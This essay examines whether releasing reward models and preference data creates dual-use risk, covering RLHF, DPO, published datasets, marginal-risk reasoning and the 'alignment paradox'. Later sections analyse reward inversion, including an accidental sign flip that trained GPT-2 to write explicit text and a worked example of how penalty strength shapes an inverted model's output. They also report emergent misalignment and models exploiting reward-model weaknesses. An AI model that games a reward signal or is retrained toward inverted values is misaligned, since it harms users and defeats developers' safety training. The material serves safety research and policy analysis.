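# Is releasing reward models and preference data a dual-use hazard?

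## What reward models and preference data are, and what has been published

A reward model is a program that scores answers to predict how much people would prefer them. It learns from preference data, which consist of prompts with two or more answers each and a label marking which answer somebody judged better. Developers use both to turn a raw language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Since 2022, companies and university groups have put many reward models and preference datasets online, often under licences that let anyone download and reuse them.

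A technology is dual-use if it can serve both good and harmful ends. The worry about these releases is that a scoring rule for telling good answers from bad ones could in principle help someone train a model towards the bad ones, and save them the work of building the rule themselves. How much it would help in practice depends on how the training works and on what the published files contain, which varies a great deal.

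### From predicting text to following instructions

In pre-training, a developer trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, of which there are usually billions. The model absorbs a lot about the world this way, but nothing in pre-training favours answering a question over continuing with more questions. Fine-tuning is further training that teaches the model to answer. Safety fine-tuning is the part that teaches it to refuse or avoid harmful requests.

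The standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the model produced several answers to each prompt, the contractors ranked them, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, which involved no human labelling, the model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to favour answers that scored well.

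A small amount of human data had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues noted that these preferences were mostly those of their own labellers and researchers, rather than those of people in general.

The usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of asking people to write more good answers is that judging is much easier than writing, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. For example, most people can say which of two poems is better even if they couldn't write either.

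### The scoring rule and the training objective

To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a. The probability that a person prefers a to b is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training the reward model means adjusting it until the labels people actually gave come out as probable as possible; for each pair the quantity to minimise is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

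Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would change nothing, so a raw score of 4.2 means little by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy inferred from comparisons, to be checked by how well it predicts new comparisons and by what happens when someone trains on it. The formula is also symmetrical, so swapping every label would reverse the sign of the best-fitting scores. The labels therefore determine which end of the scale counts as good.

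The reinforcement learning step then looks for a model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and π_ref is the model before this step. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old model's, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

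The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured what happens outside that range. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which means the language model was learning that reward model's quirks. Larger reward models were more robust, but NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models are among the best-documented open releases, still reports the problem in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It found that larger and more capable language models increasingly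 exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one.

There is a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the ideal model takes each answer's old probability and scales it up or down according to its reward. Solving that relation backwards gives the reward in terms of the two models,

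$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{(a term that depends only on the prompt)}$$

and since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, the awkward last term cancels. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a quantity that contains no separate reward model:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right)$$

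where a is the better answer and b the worse. In plain terms, training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and pushes hardest on the pairs the model currently gets wrong. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reinforcement learning and no fresh answers from the model during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as the older method.

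With DPO, someone who has a preference dataset can train a model on it without a reward model. DPO also shows that a fine-tuned model, compared with its starting point, amounts to a scoring rule, usually called an implicit reward. A developer who publishes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain) both before and after preference training has therefore in effect published a scorer too. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Skywork-Reward* that implicit rewards are generally worse at ranking answers than models built for that purpose.

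### Five kinds of artefact

A **general quality reward model** is a file of parameters that anyone who downloads it can run to score any answer to any prompt. Older designs output only a number. Newer "generative" ones are full language models that write out their reasoning before they judge. NVIDIA's generative models take a conversation and two candidate answers, and return a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. One of them, which NVIDIA (2025) released under its own open model licence, instead scores an answer by how well it fulfils a principle the user types in, so the user chooses what counts as good.

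A reward model can favor harmful answers even though its file contains no harmful text to read. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, presumably because a full answer to a dangerous question is more helpful than a refusal. Developers therefore tend to mix in safety examples. For instance, the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on synthetic safety data as well as general human preferences.

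**Safety reward models and classifiers** score or label harm specifically. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a Peking University project, separates harm from helpfulness. Its annotators ranked every answer twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so detailed instructions for making an illegal drug rank high for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness. The team used these rankings to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate "cost model" for harm, and also trained a classifier that marks a question and its answer together as safe or unsafe. Someone who downloads such a model again receives parameters and no readable text, but can use it to tell fairly precisely which of two answers does more harm.

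A preference dataset consists of text. Each entry has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, sometimes with ratings or comments. General collections hold ordinary requests about cooking, code or homework, while safety collections deliberately include harmful text. To build Anthropic's safety collection, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and, at each turn, picked the *more* harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The "better" answer in these pairs is therefore only the one the worker didn't pick as more harmful.

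Preference data is often not very good. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the 42,000 "harmless" answers in Anthropic's data and sorted them by hand. Only 11.8% were the hoped-for refusal or explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were themselves harmful, and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. Both the preferred and the rejected answers therefore include dangerous or abusive text, and the dataset is less useful for teaching models safety than its name implies. The models that wrote the answers date from 2022 or earlier, which presumably limits how much expertise the harmful ones contain.

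Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, was released with transcripts of about 40,000 such attacks. The transcripts don't include pairs of better and worse responses. According to Anthropic's documentation, each record also has a harmlessness score from a reward model, and a sample of the attacks has short tags describing the attacker's goal. The dataset contains harmful text by design. Ji and colleagues drew on it for the prompts in BeaverTails.

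**Automatic graders** are programs that check a model's output, so some tasks can be graded without human preference data. These releases contain problems together with answer keys, tests or checking code. When NVIDIA trained its model on software repairs, a verifier ran hidden tests on the finished code and returned pass or fail. Automatic graders can also be used for safety. In another part of that training, the model read documents with malicious instructions planted in them, and a checker recorded whether it then called the tool the attacker wanted.

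Reward models and preference datasets provide a working definition of success at some skill, usually without containing harmful text. Their importance has grown quickly. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of development, and its own runs use no KL penalty. Where a task has no strict right answer, a developer may write a rubric and prompt a general language model, called a judge model, to score answers in place of a trained reward model. The developer then needs no one else's reward data, but does need a capable model that won't refuse to grade.

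### What is public

The table lists the main releases. "Harmful text" means text that the makers included on purpose.

| Release | What is in it | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (2022), from Bai and colleagues | Roughly 155,000 comparisons, of which about 42,000 concern harmlessness | Yes, in the harmlessness part |
| Anthropic's attack transcripts (2022) | About 40,000 conversations | Yes |
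| BeaverTails (2023), from Ji and colleagues | 333,963 safety labels on question-answer pairs; 361,903 comparisons on each of two scales | Yes; 55% labelled unsafe |
| Skywork-Reward (2024), from Liu and colleagues | 81,973 comparisons; two reward models built on 27-billion and 8-billion-parameter models | In a small part |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), from NVIDIA | More than 40,000 human-annotated samples | No |
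| Nemotron reward models (March and June 2026), from NVIDIA | Two generative reward models, of 235 and 550 billion parameters | Parameters only |

The Anthropic total is an estimate based on Chehbouni and colleagues' finding that the helpful part makes up about 73% of the data. In their audit, they counted over 1,000 citations of the dataset, which was the first open one of its kind, and more than 200 models trained on it. The *Anthropic HH-RLHF* entry in AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset catalogue, lists it under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences.

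BeaverTails came out in two versions, the first with about 30,000 question-answer pairs and the second eleven times larger. The second version's total counts each annotator's label separately, and the version contains 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs built on 16,851 prompts. The labels are noisy. Annotators agreed with one another 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, where random choice would give about 50%.

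Lambert considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer series the best example of openly published human preferences, because NVIDIA documented how it collected them. HelpSteer2 was small, with about 10,000 pairs, and each answer was rated on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, under the CC BY 4.0 licence. It covers science, programming and multilingual tasks, and its annotators came from more than 80 countries to work in 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages.

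Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward without collecting new human judgements. They filtered about 378,000 pairs from public sources down to about 82,000. In nearly three-quarters of the remaining pairs, a language model wrote the answers and an earlier reward model labelled them, so published reward models already help to produce new published preference data. The safety portion is 6,709 pairs, about 8%. Each of these contains a refusal and an answer that complies, and the refusal is labelled as better only when the prompt is harmful.

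The newest large releases are reward models. NVIDIA used *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), released under the Apache 2.0 licence, to train its Nemotron 3 Super. In June NVIDIA (2026) released another reward model, based on its largest model, under the OpenMDW-1.1 licence. The release page lists it with the finished model and its training datasets, so an outsider can download both a large open model and the reward model used to train it. NVIDIA has not done this for every model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, describes RLHF as part of the training but lists no reward model among the released checkpoints. NVIDIA continues to release grading material, such as the olympiad problems it used for reinforcement learning, which came with *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) under CC BY 4.0.

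Releases remain in use for years. In September 2026, *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) pooled 148,211 pairs from public collections, including HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and the 2023 set UltraFeedback. In November, *RightDiff* (2026) still trained on the Skywork pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two less familiar human datasets: PRISM, whose participants rated each answer from 1 to 100, and Community Alignment, whose participants picked a favourite out of four.

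### What the leading laboratories keep private

The published reward models and preference data are a small and somewhat dated sample of what exists. *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* (2023), a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, called the reward model the one part of the RLHF pipeline that outsiders had never been able to examine substantively, and asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading lab to give researchers access. The large open reward models of 2026 come from NVIDIA, and nothing comparable is public for the reward models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

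Preference data is mostly private too. Liu and colleagues report that for Llama 2, in 2023, Meta combined about 1.5 million public comparisons with 1.4 million of its own. Meta's internal data alone is about nine times the size of Anthropic's whole public set. Lambert puts a typical vendor contract for new human data at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away, and adds that contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

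Laboratories also withhold the instructions they give to labellers, which can run to many pages and define what counts as a "better" response. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it on his course site. He points out that outsiders need both the instructions and the data to check whether a finished model reflects what its labellers were told to reward.

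## The argument that release is a hazard, premise by premise

Almost anything that helps a developer train a good model could help somebody train a bad one, so calling reward models and preference data dual-use settles little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review published that February, distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A hazard is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Marginal risk is how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. For example, a list of common passwords is a hazard, but publishing another one creates almost no marginal risk because attackers already have plenty.

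One way to write marginal risk is

$$\Delta R = \sum_h \big[P(h \mid \text{release}) - P(h \mid \text{no release})\big] \, S(h)$$

where h runs over the possible harms, P is the probability of each and S is its severity. The subtraction matters a lot when a release mainly saves people money. Suppose that 100 people want to train a model to write scam messages, and 95 of them would manage it anyway. A free reward model that halves their costs can add at most five more, plus any newcomers whom the lower price attracts, unless it also makes the finished models more dangerous.

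Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it as central to many current analyses. Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone alleging a danger to name the threat and the people behind it, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, consider how defences would adapt, and state their assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had such tools, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person.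 The software judgement dates from early 2024, when models were much worse at finding flaws than they are now.

The answer also depends on the baseline. If developers compare each new reward model with those already online, almost no release will look harmful, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small additions can amount to a large one. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recommend that researchers ignore the fact that someone else will soon publish the same thing and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A university group deciding whether to release one file can reasonably compare it with what is already online, but a rule for all such files needs to account for their combined effect.

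### The five premises

The case for treating a release as hazardous enough to withhold runs as follows:

1. The released file encodes what counts as harmful.
2. Someone can turn that information round, so that it rewards harm instead of discouraging it.
3. Doing so is cheaper, or works better, than the other ways of getting a harmful model.
4. Somebody would do it, and nobody can recall the file once it is out.
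5. Restricting the file would prevent more harm than it would cause.

A file that encodes harm in an invertible form is a hazard. It adds to risk only if inverting it works better than the alternatives and someone would actually do it. Even then, withholding the file makes sense only if doing so does more good than damage. The premises concern particular files, so all five might hold for one reward model and fail for another.

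### The alignment paradox

In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) make the best-known argument that someone can use safety information against its purpose. They argue that to teach a model to behave well, developers have to train it to distinguish good from bad more sharply. Once the model represents that distinction separately from everything else it has learned, an adversary may be able to reverse it and leave the rest intact. West and Aydin call this "sign-inversion" and conclude that the better developers align a model, the easier they may make it to misalign.

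Reversing a reward model's preferences is trivial in theory because the Bradley-Terry formula is symmetric. A model that scores the preferred answer higher 80% of the time will score the rejected one higher 80% of the time once someone negates its scores.

West and Aydin give three examples, all about language models:

- **Changing the model's internal state.** While a model prepares an answer, its state is a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed "steering vector" to that list can push a neutral answer towards a political slant, and subtracting it pushes the other way. The more cleanly the model separates good from bad, the more accurately such a vector captures the difference.
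- **Changing the prompt.** Theoretical work that they cite found that a long enough prompt can amplify any misaligned tendency left in a model. Training that tendency down towards zero also sharpens the model's sense of good and bad, which in their view makes the amplification more effective.
- **Changing the answer.** An adversary lets a well-behaved model answer normally, then has a second model rewrite the answer to fit other values. Training the second model takes pairs of acceptable and slanted texts, and the well-behaved model can be made to supply them.

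A forerunner of this idea is the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous double of a video game character. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* set it out in 2023, arguing that training a chatbot to have a good property makes the exact opposite easier to elicit. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, objected that this shouldn't happen with simple properties when the training text already contains both the property and its opposite.

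In an opinion article with no experiment of its own, West and Aydin claim that alignment separates good from bad inside a model and that this separation favours the attacker. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters a model needs to produce harmful answers. Setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that disable refusal, and left most other abilities largely intact. This separation between harmful generation and other abilities was clearer in safety-trained models than in the versions before that training. In one open model with published intermediate versions, it emerged gradually, especially after preference training. That fits the first half of the paradox, although Orgad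 and colleagues used the separation to remove harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that separation can help defenders. They trained small models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. Without steering, they were more toxic, but steering could make them less toxic than models trained on clean text alone, up to a point. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) describes the same tension, in which the internal structure that lets developers control a model also gives attackers a way past its safety training.

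Evidence is mixed on whether better-aligned models are easier to corrupt. *Safety Paradox* (2026) provides evidence that they are. It reports that, in tests on 30 open-source models and several frontier systems, greater safety awareness made models more vulnerable to an attack that exploits their own judgement of what is harmful.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), provides evidence against the claim that better alignment makes models easier to corrupt. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A version without safety training became misaligned to about the same degree. When the team instead used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, the version without safety training became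 substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. If the claim were correct, the safety-trained versions should have become more misaligned in both experiments. The test is indirect, because the malice was a side effect of the training and the team was not trying to invert the model's values.

The difference probably arises because in reinforcement learning a model learns only from its own answers, so it can't learn from harmful answers it never gives. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things. They concluded that a model trained on its own answers keeps a "safety buffer" that training on answers from elsewhere bypasses. The buffer isn't reliable, since larger models did less harm in a therapy setting (a correlation of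 −0.84 between size and harmful exploitation) but more in a general advice setting (+0.81).

Someone using a reward model in the standard way has to wait for the target model to produce harmful answers before they can be rewarded, whereas a preference dataset already contains such answers. If the buffer also holds against deliberate attacks, a dataset with full harmful answers is more useful for corrupting a safety-trained model than a reward model built from the same data. An attacker who starts from a model without safety training does not face this obstacle.

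### From aligned models to published reward data

In all three of West and Aydin's examples, the adversary already has a capable, well-behaved model. Reaching a conclusion about published reward data takes several more steps.

For the argument to work, the file would have to separate good from bad about as cleanly as the model does. It often doesn't, as the noisy labels in BeaverTails and in Anthropic's safety data show. The responses that a general reward model scores lowest probably include factual errors, rudeness and gibberish as well as competent help with crimes. Reversing the sign of the score rewards all of these, and gibberish is the easiest to produce.

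The target model would also need to be capable of the harmful task, since a reward model may be able to tell which of two answers is more dangerous without being able to write either. Orgad and colleagues found that these abilities can be separated. Their altered models could no longer produce much harmful content but still identified harmful requests and explained the dangers.

Finally, the file would have to give the adversary something that a well-behaved model doesn't. Here the paradox partly weakens the case for withholding. If an adversary can get as many pairs of acceptable and slanted text as they like from any well-aligned chatbot, they have little need of a published dataset. The stronger the paradox is for models, the less risk publishing preference data adds.

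### How much a reward model adds

*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a 2023 forum post, makes the opposing argument that a model's capabilities come mostly from pre-training, and that preference training draws them out in a form people like. A published reward model should therefore add little to what a malicious user's model can do. The post takes no firm position on whether companies should release their largest language models, but describes reward models as much safer to release.

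The post also claims large benefits, which the author describes as cuts in the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a model well-behaved. With a free reward model, a developer saves money and time on labelling and has less reason to ship an unaligned model. Outsiders could look for faults in the scoring rule and see whose values it reflects. One commenter warned that, even without inverting a public reward model, people could tune dishonest text to score well on it, as website owners tune pages for search engines. A reply suggested publishing one scorer for training and keeping another secret for testing.

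The claim that capability comes from pre-training is less accurate than it used to be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pre-training. Even in 2023, the InstructGPT results, which the post mentions, had shown that preference training greatly affects what users can get out of a model, though it may add few new facts. Still, a reward model for general helpfulness would mostly bring out general helpfulness, which anyone can get from a finished open-weight model without training anything.

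The post's reassurance is harder to reconcile with its own forecast. The author expects reward models to need more and more expert feedback, because someone who can't follow a mathematical proof can't judge whether it deserves a reward. A reward model trained on that feedback would contain knowledge that most people lack, including knowledge of a dangerous field if the experts worked in one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment techniques often fail to prevent misuse, but it doesn't follow that they facilitate it. Any test of marginal risk needs this distinction. For example, a small amount of further training can remove an open-weight model's safety fine-tuning. This shows that the safeguard is weak, but it counts against releasing reward data only if the data makes the removal easier or the resulting model more dangerous.

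Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do argue that alignment techniques facilitate misuse, because nobody can carry out a plan with a system that doesn't reliably follow instructions. They note that Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their method of training on AI feedback makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". But this argument is about methods, and it concerns hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every cognitive task. The methods for training on preferences have been public for years, so withholding a reward model or preference dataset would not make them less available.

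### Who would use it, and whether anyone could stop them

An attacker can use a reward model to corrupt a chatbot only if they can also retrain the chatbot, whereas anyone who can talk to it can try to trick it with a prompt. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For reward data, that means people who can run preference training but can't collect or generate suitable labels. That group may be small, because a capable chatbot can easily label answers.

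Its size doesn't limit the harm, though. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's. They stress that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and release the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. The question is therefore whether anyone with the skill would do this and release the result.

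The least controversial premise is that nobody can recall a release. Hosting sites can take a file down, which deters casual users, but people can still share existing copies. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about model weights, and it applies equally to reward models, which are also files of weights, and to datasets, which are often easier to copy. Since a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a file but not a decision to publish it, uncertainty gives some reason to wait, though not a decisive one, because delay also has drawbacks.

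The hardest premise to assess is how the harms of release compare with its benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can fix it in weeks and send the fix out automatically, but nobody can patch a harmful model running on someone else's computer. Defenders can, however, use published reward models and safety data to train filters and study failures, and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework deliberately leaves out all the other benefits of open science. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that their test isn't enough to decide on a release, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, attempts to weigh them for models and concludes that open release has usually been worthwhile but that some highly capable models may be too dangerous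 to release openly, at least at first. Its argument is based on what the models themselves can do, so it applies to a reward model only if that reward model makes dangerous abilities much easier to obtain.

### Three test cases

The following releases are invented. They differ in which premises are in doubt.

**Case A is a general quality scorer.** A university group publishes an 8-billion-parameter reward model that gives any answer a single score. The training pairs came from ordinary requests about cooking, code, homework and letters, and nobody deliberately included dangerous prompts. The model favours accurate, complete and polite answers. It may also have learned something about harm, but the group never measured this. Someone who wanted to misuse it could try reward inversion, or could use it as intended to make an already harmful model more fluent and helpful.

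**Case B: a safety dataset with full harmful answers.** A company publishes 20,000 requests for dangerous help so that other developers can teach their models to refuse. Each request comes with a refusal, labelled better, and a complete harmful answer, labelled worse. A capable recent model wrote the harmful answers with its safeguards switched off. The file plainly encodes what counts as harmful. An attacker could reverse the labels to train a model to comply, but could also just read the answers, in which case they should be compared with what search engines, libraries and existing models already provide.

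**Case C: a reward model trained on experts' grades in a dangerous skill.** Specialists in a hazardous branch of laboratory biology grade thousands of attempts at difficult problems in their field. An AI lab trains a reward model on the grades to measure how close new AI models are to expert level, and considers publishing it so that others can run the same test. The file contains no readable text, but a malicious user could train a model to score higher on it. They would not need to invert the score, because a higher score already means a more competent attempt. It is uncertain how much of the specialists' knowledge the reward model contains, and whether a model trained on it would learn the skill or only learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

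## Inverting a reward model

Reward inversion can produce a harmful model or a merely broken one, depending on which answers the reward model scores lowest.

### The sign flip at OpenAI

OpenAI once inverted a reward model by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes training the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. Labellers chose the most positive of four continuations of each passage. The team told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was happy. The team trained a reward model on these choices and then trained GPT-2 to score higher on it, with a KL penalty to keep the text close to ordinary English.

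A bug introduced by a code change flipped the sign of the reward. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the prompt was. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

Normally they would have expected gibberish. They write that a flipped reward usually produces incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model went on writing natural language. This sounds backwards, since reversing a penalty on strange text ought to encourage strange text. The likely explanation is that their formula puts the penalty inside the reward:

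$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score and R is what the training algorithm tries to raise. Flipping the sign of R reverses both the score and the penalty for drifting away from ordinary English, so the model is rewarded for scoring badly and for drifting. Flipping the penalty a second time restores it. GPT-2 was then training towards the lowest scores while the penalty kept its sentences coherent.

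The penalty matters even when the sign is right. A model that the team trained to raise an automatic positivity score without any penalty wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

This run probably updated its reward model with fresh human ratings, which an attacker with a downloaded reward model would lack. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any labeller should be able to halt a bad run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord. That implies people were still rating GPT-2's output during training. In this kind of set-up, the team periodically retrains the reward model on new ratings so that it stays accurate as the language model's writing changes. Without that retraining, a downloaded reward model makes larger errors as the language model's output moves away from the text the reward model was built to judge.

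The harm was also easy to reach. GPT-2 could already write explicit text, and the instructions had singled out such text as bad. The accident proves that inversion can produce fluent, offensive output, but it is little evidence of whether inversion can elicit a skill the model barely has.

### Why the KL penalty decides the result

The training objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, the same one that DPO relies on. Ordinary training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). With the score negated and the penalty intact, the solution becomes

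$$\pi_{\mathrm{inv}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{-r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two things determine how often the inverted model gives an answer: how likely the answer was at the start and how badly it scores. A large β means a strong penalty, and the starting probabilities then matter most. As β shrinks, the score takes over.

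Suppose a model has only four possible answers to a question. The table gives their starting probabilities, their rewards and their shares after inversion at three penalty strengths.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 2 | 40% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Mediocre | 27.9% | 0 | 43% | 24% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | −6 | 3% | 34% | 95% |
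| Insulting | 2% | −3 | 14% | 34% | 5% |

For β = 1, the insulting answer's weight is 0.02 × e³, or about 0.402, and the gibberish answer's is 0.001 × e⁶, or about 0.403. The good answer's weight falls to 0.095 and the mediocre one's stays at 0.279. The weights total 1.179, so the insulting answer's probability is 0.402 / 1.179, or about 34%.

That is also about the highest probability the insulting answer can reach in this example. A stronger penalty keeps the model too close to its original behavior, while a weaker one makes gibberish the most likely answer, because its score is low enough to outweigh its tiny starting probability. If the bug had reversed the penalty along with the score, the model would produce only gibberish at every value of β, since gibberish has both the lowest score and the lowest starting probability. Ziegler and colleagues expected this kind of incoherent text.

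The result is very different if gibberish doesn't score badly. Suppose the reward model measures only offensiveness and gives the gibberish a 0. At β = 0.5, the insulting answer gets more than 96% of the probability, and weakening the penalty further only increases its share. An attacker would therefore much rather invert a scale on which harm scores lowest. Some safety reward models use such a scale by design. For example, the harmlessness scorer in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* learned to predict which replies the attackers had found less harmful, so a lower score means a more harmful reply. The toxicity score that researchers inverted in a drug-design program was also of this kind.

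The formula describes where training ends up if it runs to completion, which may be far from where it is when someone stops it. Ziegler and colleagues compared their correctly trained models with the exact solution and found a significant gap after two million continuations, though further training largely closed it. Reinforcement learning also can't reward an answer until the model produces it, and a modern chatbot almost never writes gibberish. Training may well produce insults before it reaches gibberish, and an attacker who reads the output can stop when the insults appear. The formula therefore makes inversion look somewhat less useful than it could be to a careful attacker.

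Real training can also make unexpected answers more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports experiments in which two small chat models learned from pairs of their own answers to unsafe prompts, with refusals marked as better. The training sometimes made refusals less likely and harmful answers more likely. Making one answer less likely doesn't determine which other answer becomes more likely, and this is as much a problem for an attacker as for a developer.

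### What reward models score lowest

The toy case assumes that gibberish scores below insults. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tests which answers actually score lowest on ten leading open reward models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

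The results differed a lot, even between two models from the same developer. One, built on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanities and words for violence. The other, built on Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. Inverting the Gemma-based model might at first produce abuse, while inverting the Llama-based one would mostly produce broken code. Both also gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups, probably because these words appear so often in the rejected answers of safety data, so a low score doesn't prove that a word is harmful.

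Longer answers look less useful to an attacker. Christian and colleagues searched automatically for the strings of tokens that the Gemma-based model would score lowest. The model's lowest-scoring single words were violent and scored about −9.6. The lowest-scoring strings, which answered a slightly different question, scored about −17 but were junk, made up almost entirely of code fragments.

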